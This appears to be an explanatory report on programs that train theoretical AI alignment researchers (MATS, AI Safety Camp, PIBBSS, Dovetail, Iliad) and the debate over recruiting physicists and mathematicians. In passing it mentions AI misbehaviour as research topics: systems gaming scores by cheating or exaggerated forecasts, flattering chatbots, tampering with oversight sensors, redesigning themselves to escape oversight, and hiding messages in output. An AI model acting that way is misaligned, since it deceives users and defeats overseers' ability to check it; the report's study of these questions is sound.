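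The alumni who did not answer could change this figure a great deal. If the 72 who answered were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. About 56 of the 72 were doing alignment work, so the share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the others were doing such work and 90% if all of them were. The share is probably below 78%, because successful alumni are probably more likely to fill in a survey from a program they liked.

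The published results don't separate the streams, so they don't show whether theorists did better or worse than average. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent who was clearly a theorist described their work as "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's team. That team left MIRI at about the time of the survey, so the answer may have been out of date within months.

The second survey went out in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. That was a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by the time it invited applications for summer 2026. The analysis of the results is unsigned, but someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly wrote it, because it was part of an effort to improve MATS's selection process.

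This survey provides very little information about theory. The analysis breaks down the results by cohort instead of by track, and the tables include only the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later, so they leave out anyone who worked with Soares in winter 2022–23 and did not return. Each group also has only 4 to 20 people.

The analysis gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" in its text, but its table shows 83 to 100% for every cohort. The table also shows between half and all of each cohort at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. When respondents explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, so the analysis's conclusion that connections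 and credentials mattered more holds only if the résumé, connections and reference answers are added together.

MATS has also asked fellows what they would have done without the program, which comes closer to measuring its counterfactual effect. In winter 2023–24, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one. Up to 37% might therefore have worked on alignment anyway, though perhaps less productively. One summer 2023 fellow would have been writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics, "probably unrelated to alignment". This is the most valuable kind of answer for a field that needs mathematicians, but a single case can't show how common it was.

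Publications are an even worse guide. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists eight papers from the cohort with the most agent foundations mentors, and seven of them are mainly experiments on AI systems. The one mathematical paper has 11 citations, the fewest of the eight, while a paper on chatbots that flatter their users has 757. Anyone who judged the streams by citations would have closed the theory streams first, but much of the cohort's theory may have appeared in forum posts, which the list leaves out.

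### Where some of the fellows went

The careers of alumni featured on the MATS website are the easiest to follow, though these alumni are more successful than most. Their careers still show that a fellow's stream only loosely predicts their later work.

Thomas Larsen worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter. Without MATS, he would have taught himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked the mathematics, and he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. In a testimonial published by MATS, he estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise, and says he came away with a much deeper understanding of the problem. He also wrote a detailed overview of the field's approaches during this time.

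Larsen continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In 2026 he was a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Two theory mentors had helped him think about which problems were most important, and he ended up working outside theory. Soares made a similar move when MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. For AI safety as a whole, Larsen's fellowships may have been a great success, but they did not add a long-term researcher to agent foundations.

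A fellow could do theory in a stream that was not mainly mathematical. Johannes Treutlein, for example, worked with Hubinger in summer 2022 and afterwards studied predictions that can change what they predict, with Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson. Their paper is the mathematical one with 11 citations. Forecasters are often scored by a rule designed to give honest forecasts the best expected score. This works for the weather, but not when announcing a forecast affects the outcome.

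Suppose the probability of a bank run is 30% plus half the probability a forecaster announces. Announcing 60% would be accurate, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. Under a standard scoring rule, the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the announcement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty for announcing 60% is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100%, the probability of a run rises to 80% and the average penalty falls to 0.20. The forecaster therefore does better by exaggerating, which makes a run more likely. An AI system trained to predict well could have the same incentive.

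The four authors proved that, for yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule can bring the best announcement as close to accurate as desired if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also proved that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes. Treutlein then started a doctorate at UC Berkeley, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, testing alignment methods for weaknesses. He has moved towards prosaic alignment, where his theoretical work may still be useful.

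Jesse Hoogland went the other way. While in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in winter 2022–23, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, this prompted him to help organise a conference on singular learning theory and alignment, and then another on interpretability, which led to a new research agenda. He now runs Timaeus, which works on that agenda. He returned to MATS as a mentor a year after his fellowship, and led the singular learning theory track at the first ILIAD conference. MATS gave him time and contacts, but he seems to have found his subject outside the stream's original agenda.

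David Udell, a fellow in the same cohort, also began with experiments. He co-wrote a paper on steering a language model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Three years later he helped announce the 2026 agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon. Another MATS alumnus founded Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations.

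## What did AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and Dovetail offer theorists?

AI Safety Camp lets less established people lead a team. Alex Altair, the MATS alumnus who founded Dovetail, led a project there before he had any fellows of his own. MATS would probably not have made him a mentor at that stage, because it builds its streams around experienced researchers. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs academics from other sciences with alignment mentors. It is now called Principles of Intelligence and is Iliad's parent organisation. Dovetail pays fellows to work on its own agent foundations agenda.

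| | AI Safety Camp, 2026 | PIBBSS, 2023 | Dovetail, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The project lead | The fellow and mentor together | The fellow, within the group's agenda |
| How people are matched | Leads choose their own teams | Organisers pair fellows with mentors | The two leaders interview applicants |
| Length | 3 months, about 10 hours a week | 3 months, half of it in Prague | 10 weeks, half to full time; a year for some |
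| Pay and support | Small stipends when money allows | Housing and an office in Prague | £36,000 a year, pro rata |

### Theory projects at AI Safety Camp

*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes the camp's yearly cycle. People propose projects in September and spend October improving them with the organisers' help. Applications to join a team open in November, project leads interview applicants in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April. For the 2025 camp, 405 people applied to join 32 projects, or about 13 per project.

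The organisers accept any project that meets a minimum standard, which includes a sensible account of how the work would reduce risk, so projects do not compete for places. This suits theorists with unusual ideas, but a newcomer can easily end up on a weak project. Chris Leong, who had led a project, thought the camp should filter more strictly because its participants are too new to judge projects for themselves. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied that a sensible account of how the work would help was already one of the main criteria. Answering another donor, Linsefors argued that many people would learn more from a mediocre project than on their own.

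The camp has included a few theory projects in most years.

| Year | Project | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bounded rationality | $30,000 from a donor |
| 2021 | Pessimistic agents | $3,000 grant |
| 2021 | Agents with several objectives | $46,000 in two grants |
| 2022 | Modularity | $125,000 grant and two more years of work |
| 2023 | Soft optimisation | A short write-up |
| 2024 | The agent structure problem | A post, then Dovetail |
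| 2024 | Agents that aim for "good enough" | A series of posts |
| 2026 | Agents that try to increase human power; AI that redesigns itself to escape oversight; why AI may struggle to have integrity | – |

Jeremy Gillen led the 2023 project on soft optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. His team began with an algorithm called a quantilizer. Suppose an AI system can choose among 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest score gets it by cheating. A system that maximises its score will always choose that plan. A quantilizer set to 10% picks at random from the 100 best plans, so it cheats only 1% of the time. It can never make a bad plan more than ten times as likely as a random choice would. The team planned to study variations on this idea, but according to AI Safety Camp's summary, its six members spent most of their time discussing what agents are and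 working through toy examples.

At least one member, Cecilia Wood, went on from the camp to the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, where she studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. She asked whether such an agent would keep a mild form of optimisation, such as a quantilizer's, or replace it with something more aggressive. This question is close to the tiling problem that MIRI had worked on since its first workshop.

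The camp's 2022 project was about modularity. A system is modular if its parts work mostly independently, like the organs of an animal. If trained neural networks are modular too, researchers could study them one part at a time. One of the team's first outputs was a review of biologists' theories of how modularity evolves, posted on LessWrong that April. Lucius Bushnaq, a team member, later wrote that the research had continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. He thought that without the camp he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and possibly not at all. He wrote this to support the camp's fundraiser, but it is still one of the clearest accounts any theorist has given of the difference one of these programs made. In 2024 he was an announced speaker at the first ILIAD conference.

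By 2026 only about three of the camp's 27 projects were mainly theoretical. Matt Farr, who led one of them, had already presented his idea at ODYSSEY. He worries that AI systems will propose new AI designs that people's methods of interpretation and control don't work on. His team planned to make this argument more formal. Jobst Heitzig's team worked on agents that gently increase humans' long-term power instead of maximising a measure of what humans want.

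### How many researchers did the camp produce?

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to assess the camp. Arb was not a neutral choice, because its directors were alumni of the camp and the camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there. Arb's directors and the camp's organisers could also comment on the assessment before publication, although one of its two authors, Sam Holton, investigated independently.

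Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research surveyed participants from every AI Safety Camp, and about 10% of them, 24 people, answered. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which took place online. Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something after it, not counting their camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin were left with eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

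In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp changed nobody else's career. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. With only eight people out of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15% by chance alone.

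They combined this range with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. This put the cost per new researcher between $6,000, with the lowest budget and 10% of participants becoming researchers, and $60,000, with the highest budget and only 5% doing so. Their middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. By comparison, a grant for one person to study AI safety for a year cost $53,000 on average.

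These figures leave out the participants' time. If 100 people each work 150 hours, the total is 15,000 hours, which at the 7.9% rate is about 1,900 hours, or roughly a working year, for each new researcher. People learn during that time, and some of the projects are useful, but the camp is cheap partly because most of the people working in it are close to being volunteers.

When the assessment appeared, a commenter from MATS objected that mentors are scarcer than money, so it makes little sense to compare the cost of producing a new researcher with the cost of funding an existing one. The commenter also said that MATS mainly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway, an effect that an estimate of conversions would miss. Linsefors agreed about MATS but rejected the idea that the two programs were stages of one pipeline, since some people lead a camp project one year and join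 someone else's the next.

Estimates of the camp's research output also depended heavily on assumptions. Someone from Arb estimated that the camp produced 333 years of research per $1 million, assuming each new researcher would work for ten years. After a reader pointed out that the framework Arb was borrowing heavily discounts later years and values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist, Arb revised the figure to about 75.

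The assessment contains almost no evidence about theorists. If a tenth of the participants worked on theory, the sample of 101 would have included about ten theorists, and at the average rate fewer than one of them would have been a convert. Among the people Holton and Yagudin named as the camp's successes, only Bushnaq has a clear connection to theory. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

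### Money

In January 2024, as 130 team members were just starting work, AI Safety Camp's organisers published an appeal, "This might be the last AI Safety Camp". One donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, but the organisers needed another $21,000 or they would have to return the $7,000. They warned that a program is hard to restart once its organisers have found other jobs. The appeal worked, and they eventually raised about $103,000 for the 2025 camp, most of it from small donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

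It's unclear why the larger funders held back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told the organisers that about 100 projects had applied to it and that money had become scarcer since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community. Linsefors also pointed to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, after which AI safety groups generally had less money. But one reader of the 2024 appeal thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for holding back, and at least one grantmaker thought the quality of the projects had fallen. Linsefors answered that a program open to many approaches will always include projects that a given person dislikes.

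The shortage affected participants directly. For 2026, AI Safety Camp budgeted stipends of $1,500 for each project lead and $1,000 for each team member who needed one. A team member's stipend comes to less than $7 an hour for 150 hours of work. For 2025, the organisers planned to pay the leads first, then team members in low-income countries, and the rest only if money was left over, but none was. An independent theorist with no savings may have to turn down the camp, which a physicist with a salary can treat as a hobby for a few months.

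AI Safety Camp has survived so far. The organisers had promised 25 projects in 2026 if they raised $40,000 and 35 if they raised $70,000, and they ran 27. For the following camp, SFF agreed to match donations, with up to $90,000 still available in early 2026. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed team applications as open from 13 to 29 November, so a 12th camp seems to be going ahead. The camp plans to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously, which partly answers Leong's criticism. It also wants more projects on slowing down AI development, which may take some places that would have gone to theory.

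### PIBBSS and the academics

PIBBSS looks for good researchers from other subjects. Its organisers believe that scientists who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society know things that alignment researchers need, and that no other program gives these scientists a way into alignment research. *Retrospective* (2024), by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, describes the second fellowship, which ran from June to September 2023 with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or had recently finished one, and fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than those in 2022.

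The fellows began with a retreat and a reading group on AI risk. They worked from home for the first half of the summer and then spent six weeks together in Prague. Each wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, which set out the project's goal, plan, possible causes of failure and how it might reduce risk. About 170 people attended the closing symposium. A few fellows had no mentor, because the organisers were excited by their ideas and trusted them to work alone. Ammann and Nešić thought this had worked well and could help with the shortage of mentors, which is most severe in theoretical research.

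At least five of the 18 projects were in theoretical alignment. Martín Soto worked on "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. For example, someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, pays $100 to anyone they predict would have handed over $10 on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, handing over the money looks pointless. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The problem gets harder if a distant digit of π, which the agent could calculate, replaces the coin. The agent then has to decide how much of its own reasoning to ignore. Soto looked for an algorithm with a list of desirable properties and found one that had many of them but lacked some important ones. He also worked out which of the properties conflict.

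Guillaume Corlouer tested whether singular learning theory, which describes an ideal Bayesian learner, also describes the procedure developers use to train real networks. In models with one or two adjustable numbers, the theory's predictions held when training moved into the simple kind of solution that the theory favours, but seemed to fail when training got stuck in one. This is useful to researchers who hope to apply the theory to large networks, although models this small can't settle whether it applies to them.

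The reported outcomes for 2023 are mostly testimonials. A fellow taught one mentor a theorem about when an agent would choose to leave its own decision procedure unchanged. Another fellow seriously collaborated on research with five people and on engineering with two, none of whom they would have worked with otherwise. Ammann and Nešić chose these testimonials from a survey and did not say how many others answered similarly.

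In the 2024 PIBBSS retrospective, six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine thought they would probably mentor again. The fellowship had 12 projects and had moved to a shared office in London for the full three months. PIBBSS reported that the fellows were more senior and closer to publication than the year before, and that more of them worked on present-day AI systems.

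Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, was one of two theorists who stood out in that cohort. He worked on singular learning theory's formula for how well a solution fits the data. Two different solutions can have the same values for the formula's main terms, *nL* and *λ* log *n*, and the smaller terms then determine which fits better. Liokumovich derived some of these smaller terms. PIBBSS thought he might not have moved into the subject without the fellowship, and he planned to keep working with researchers in the field.

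Magdalena Wache developed "factored space models" to study causation between levels of abstraction. They grew out of the finite factored sets that Scott Garrabrant had presented at the 2021 summit with category theorists. Standard causal diagrams work poorly when variables overlap, as the temperature of a room and the motion of its air molecules do. Hers is the only one of the 12 projects for which the retrospective links to a full paper, and Dovetail's fellows read the paper together that winter.

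### Dovetail

The agent structure problem, which Altair took to AI Safety Camp in 2024, is whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A system that reaches its goals in many different environments might have to contain a model of the world and some way of searching for plans. If theorists could prove this, safety researchers would know what to look for inside an AI system, even if nobody had deliberately put those parts there.

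Altair's team spent most of the three months getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations. So in September 2024, with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, he advertised a fellowship that paid $25 an hour. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) records that 14 people applied, he interviewed four and accepted three, and one member of his camp team joined automatically. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics and others because they knew too much for him to help them.

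By mid-February the four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours and written eight posts but no papers. Four of the posts explained existing research, two contained small original results and two set out ideas that the fellows had not yet formalised. Altair thought that most three-month projects that end in a paper are built around an experiment or have a leader such as a professor with a laboratory full of half-finished work. A team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and publish whatever it finds, but a theorist who has not found a theorem has little to publish. He also partly blamed himself, because he had let all four fellows choose different subjects, so they collaborated less and he couldn't keep up with them all. He admitted that he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research.

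He extended the fellowship by four months, and in 2025 the group won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Dovetail could now offer £36,000 a year, pro rata, for 10 weeks at first and up to a year for some fellows. Applicants who passed two interviews received £200 to write a research proposal, so both sides could test the fit before committing. The group estimated that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how it applies to the problems, so the extension matters because only four of the initial ten weeks would remain.

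One of the sample problems in the 2025 advertisement led to a paper within months. Richens and colleagues had proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. One can infer what the agent knows from its choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, "the door opens more than *k* times" and "the door opens at most *k* times". A good agent picks the more likely one. If it switches from the first goal to the second when *k* reaches about 70, it must in effect know that the lever works about 70% of the time.

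The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Santiago Cifuentes, who became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025, removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). The paper also showed that the agent can be less general than Richens and colleagues had required. Randomising therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its world. The theorem does not show where in a neural network the world model is, or whether people could read it, so it only partly answers Altair's question about structure.

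The paper came about three months after Cifuentes started, a period Altair had found too short a year earlier. Extending a recent theorem is much quicker than finding the right definitions from scratch, and the advertisement had already identified the theorem. By June, *General Agents Contain World Models* had reached people outside the field. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on language models that simulate an agent's surroundings, cites it. One citation in a long reference list is weak evidence of influence, but experimenters don't cite most work in agent foundations at all. Dovetail scheduled talks by four other fellows from the same cohort, on subjects including computational mechanics and the structure of agents with limited memory.

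### Papers and careers

AI Safety Camp has the longest list of papers, as expected of a program with 11 editions. The list includes *RL in Newcomblike Environments*, on agents whose surroundings respond to predictions of their actions, but also work on AI policy and experiments on how systems learn the wrong goals. Camp projects received about $1.4 million in follow-up grants. Roughly $200,000 of that went to the four grant-winning theory projects in the table above. Another $305,000 went to an attempt, led by Anders Sandberg and camp organiser Remmelt Ellen, to prove that very capable AI cannot be controlled.

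Most of the alumni whom the camp and PIBBSS mention have moved to work other than theory. The camp's list of jobs includes Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, several policy groups and OpenAI, although the organisers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance. PIBBSS likewise counts alumni at OpenAI and Anthropic as successes. Neither program has published what share of its theorists still do theory, and PIBBSS's retrospectives came out too soon after each fellowship to show it.

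Dovetail's *Contributors* lists Altair, a former MIRI fellow who twice dropped out of college, and four others. Two were undergraduates, at Harvard and the University of São Paulo, and one was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. The fourth, Alfred Harwood, had a doctorate in physics from University College London, where he studied feedback loops in quantum mechanics. He became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024, where he and Altair probably first worked together, and he was almost certainly the team member whom Altair kept on. By the summer of 2025, he and Altair were leading Dovetail's fellowship.

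## How have mathematicians and physicists been recruited since 2024?

In December 2024, John Wentworth argued that the usual programs look for recruits in the wrong places, which started a long dispute among theorists about whom to recruit. He thinks the field should mainly look for people with roughly the background of Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics. Since then, Iliad has run a residency, a taught course and a fellowship for mathematicians and physicists, and institutes in Sydney and London have approached established academics directly.

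### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claimed that most alignment researchers were "streetlighting". The term comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth did not try to prove this claim and referred readers to earlier essays. He wanted to explain how a field could end up working on easy problems, and began with selection.

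In his example, two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, enter a short program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice chooses "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate and soon has small results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders, who can easily see that he has achieved something but not whether it matters, keep paying him.

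Selection of this kind can work quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and in each funding round 10% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easy ones have results. If only those people continue, 5 remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones after the first round, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50% to 12.5%, and then to about 2% after the second round. Wentworth acknowledged that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

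The careers of some former MATS fellows fit this account. Thomas Larsen, for example, worked in Wentworth's own stream and later founded a policy group. But he may have left theory because he thought policy was more urgent, not because he was stuck.

Wentworth thought selection could not explain everything, because newcomers also turn away from hard problems before trying them. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. Wentworth believed that if someone argued her out of it, she would find another. This claim is difficult to test, because he can treat any reason Carol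 gives for choosing a tractable problem as a rationalisation.

People who can see a way into a hard problem should neither give up on it nor avoid it. Wentworth wrote that he had met such people, most notably physicists, and gave the participants at ILIAD as an example. He blamed the shortage of them on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In his view, these clubs had become the main route into alignment and mostly supplied ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thought the hard problems require roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. The degree itself did not matter to him, since he has only an undergraduate degree. But he had tried to train people who lacked the background, and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

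He added in the comments that he wanted physicists partly for their intelligence but mainly for their broad knowledge of applied mathematics. He said people usually start on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know from another subject and borrowing the tools that worked there.

Finally, he recommended that the new recruits form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with more venues of their own. He feared that they would otherwise learn to value the same easy results as everyone else.

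### Do the usual programs find the wrong people?

Someone from MATS disputed the facts in *The Field of AI Alignment* in a comment on the post, saying that only about 20% of the fellows in the previous four or so cohorts were undergraduates and about half of those accepted were working professionals. The commenter added that student groups were only the sixth most common source of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

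These figures are evidence against Wentworth's description of who enters MATS, but they aren't conclusive. A software engineer who applies on a friend's recommendation may have first heard about AI risk in a student club five years earlier. The figures also don't show how many fellows knew as much mathematics as a physics postdoc, which is what Wentworth cared about most.

A doctoral student in physics who studied field theory and was worried about AI then asked what someone like them should do. The student was willing to work as an underpaid assistant to a more experienced theorist while learning the subject. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, which they feared would draw them into streetlighting.

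Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, thought the fear was justified. He said a fellowship would use up the student's energy and surround them with people who were choosing between conventional projects and writing grant applications. He would rather give the student $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. The commenter from MATS replied that new researchers benefit greatly from good mentors and from peers who criticise their ideas, but agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early. The commenter hoped to find money that would let some fellows explore for one or two years. MATS opened its residency about 20 months later.

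Others doubted that the field was short of talent. One organiser had held a symposium on corrigibility (the study of how to build AI systems that let people correct them) for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, chosen mainly for their intellect. The organiser reported that the people who succeeded in the long run were motivated, had read widely about the subject and were willing to share their work online. A colleague pointed out that the French groups had not tried to recruit doctoral students. This experience is therefore better evidence against choosing people for raw ability than against Wentworth's proposal, which depends on what recruits have learned.

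The same organiser thought that Scott Aaronson, an eminent complexity theorist who worked on safety at OpenAI for a time, had mostly applied techniques he already knew and had not helped much. Aaronson later wrote the paper on random neural networks with John Dunbar for the Proceedings of ILIAD, and its reviewer called the theorem useful but a fairly straightforward extension of known results. Wentworth hoped physicists would borrow tools from another subject in this way, so the disagreement is partly about how often such borrowing addresses the hard part of the problem.

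Another commenter thought the rarest quality was a willingness to remain confused for years, and cited Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first idea to special relativity. A reader answered that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody remembers the equally obsessed people who were wrong. A funder would also find it hard to tell the two groups apart after three years without results.

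One critic argued that alignment researchers had probably lost as much time by persisting with unpromising problems as by choosing easy ones. Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. Paul Christiano, for example, once published 27 points of disagreement with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most such lists are mistaken, many people who persist are working on the wrong problem, so Alice's decision to stop may have been the most valuable thing she did.

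Leo Gao thought Wentworth expected too much of a research field, since most work in most fields is poor and a few people make progress anyway. He compared Wentworth's complaint to language researchers' past dismissal of neural networks for seeming to learn only the surface of language. When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, nobody could be sure whether its stories about unicorns were a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. Gao thought interpretability might be at a similar stage. Wentworth partly agreed, and replied that interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

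### Should theorists keep to themselves?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, responded to the praise for his conference by posting a mock letter to "John", accusing him of dismissing work he had not followed closely. In a calmer post, he wrote that he shared some of Wentworth's worries but did not want ILIAD to become part of "an alignment culture war". He called research on debate vitally important and was excited by sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a neural network. He thought blanket dismissals would antagonise people and make it harder to win support for theory. He also expected that if theory succeeded, it would do so by engaging with ordinary experimental work.

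Adam Shai of Simplex said that anyone who thinks the mainstream approach is wrong should demonstrate this with an experiment or a model, or do the job better. He saw this as more than good politics, because it is easy to fool oneself with a philosophically beautiful idea, and a concrete test is one of the main ways to find out whether one has. He warned theorists against becoming permanent outsiders who talk about interesting things and make no progress.

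Vanessa Kosoy was closer to Wentworth on recruitment. She thought prosaic research was valuable, but argued that one more researcher would now achieve much more in the field's neglected foundations. She also shared his concern that theorists would find it harder to attract people and money as prosaic alignment came to dominate the field. Arb Research's estimates imply that one recruit would add a third to the staff of Kosoy's own agenda, but at most 0.2% to the number of people who train existing models to behave better. A larger proportional increase is not always worth more, but Kosoy's argument has the advantage of holding even if prosaic research is going well.

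Kosoy was less sympathetic to isolation, which she thought had already harmed MIRI. She credited MIRI with starting the field, but wrote that it had become something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. When MIRI then gave up, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was hopeless.

The critics of isolation had the better argument. Wentworth is probably right that newcomers learn from those around them which results to admire, but members of a separate community would learn from each other in the same way. Theorists who rarely meet experimenters would also have fewer chances to find out that an assumption is false.

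### The residency

PIBBSS and Iliad ran a pilot residency in London from January 5 to February 13, 2026, for people who had or were working towards a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or who had equivalent research experience. PIBBSS offered a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and allowed exceptional applicants to take part remotely so that they could keep an academic job.

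Residents worked with a mentor to develop a research proposal and did not have to produce a paper, so the residency may have suited Alice better than most short programs. After six weeks she could explain why her problem was hard and what she would try next, even if she had no result. Iliad would help residents apply to funders such as Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and aimed to secure 6 to 24 months of further support. But the funders would still have to choose between her proposal and Bob's, so the selection Wentworth described might only come later.

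PIBBSS listed 35 possible projects and marked 20 as more developed, including some with existing teams that a resident could join. The marked projects included almost all those on how neural networks learn, as well as causality, computational mechanics and debate. A physicist who knew about renormalization, a method for describing a system at different scales, could therefore join work already under way. "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" and "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection", which cover older MIRI problems, were not marked, so a resident who chose them would have had to start almost from scratch.

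### From one course to a calendar full of them

After the pilot, Iliad split the residency into a taught course (the Iliad Intensive) and a period of mentored research (the Iliad Fellowship).

| Program | Length | 2026 cohorts | Place | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | 6 weeks | January 5 – February 13 | London | $6,000–15,000 stipend |
| Intensive | 4 weeks (3 in August) | April, June, August, September, October, November | London; Berkeley in August and October | $5,000 for travel and housing |
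| Fellowship | 11 weeks to 3 months or so | Starting in June, September, October, November and December | London; from October, London or the San Francisco Bay Area | $6,000 a month for travel and housing (September cohort) |

Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first Intensive, in April. This was a far higher rate than the one in 18 at MATS, although Iliad's applicants were probably a narrower group. Iliad planned to admit up to 30 people to each later course if it had enough good applicants and office space, but the August course had about 37. If the other four courses each had 16 to 30 participants, roughly 120 to 170 people took the Intensive in 2026.

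Iliad looked for mathematical expertise, research experience, general competence and motivation. By the summer it was describing its criterion as "estimated mathematical strength". In practice, the standard for the first course was well below that of a physics postdoc. An organiser told one reader, who had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and studied linear algebra and real analysis independently, that this would probably have been enough for a place in April, though the bar might rise. Iliad told another reader that a physics degree and a little proof-based mathematics would be enough, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could "fill in the rest".

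The answer was partly a joke, but it bears on Wentworth's claim that nothing can replace years of technical study. Students can now get help with a proof from an AI tutor at any hour, which may shorten the time it takes to learn a known subject. Wentworth wanted people with broad knowledge so that they would notice unexpected resemblances between subjects, and it is less clear that an AI tutor helps with that.

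The Fellowship is more selective. Iliad says it wants people who would typically have, or be working towards, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but it does not require one. One organiser told an applicant that it was hard to get in without either substantial mathematical research experience or a good performance on the Intensive. Someone can therefore go from the ILIAD conference to the Intensive and then to the Fellowship, much as MIRI's recruits could once go from a local group to a workshop and then to a job. According to a machine-written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the Fellowship ends as the residency did, with fellows writing a research proposal and getting help raising money for it.

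In August, Iliad (2026) announced three extra Fellowship cohorts, to start in October, November and December. Its reasons were that it had enough good applicants and that "Timelines are short". On this schedule, four cohorts would overlap in the first days of December. Each needs mentors, and the shortage of experienced theorists that limited the theory streams in MATS also affects Iliad. The announcement did not name any mentors for the new cohorts.

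### A month on the Intensive

The April course had 20 one-day modules, each running from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Participants studied for about six and a half hours a day, or about 130 hours in total, slightly less than AI Safety Camp spreads over three months. They attended lectures, read papers, held discussions and worked on mathematical and programming exercises alone or in pairs. Iliad compared the Intensive with ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that alignment researchers need, but said it would involve more mathematics and less code.

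The modules fell into five clusters:

- Three days introduced alignment and the methods AI companies use.
- Five covered learning, including singular learning theory and how to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.
- Four were about interpretability and abstraction.
- Five dealt with agency.
- Three looked at safety guarantees and their limits, including debate and hidden messages in AI output.

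In May, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) published the exercises and lecture notes in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, hoping that others would study them independently and suggest improvements. About 20 people had helped to develop the materials.

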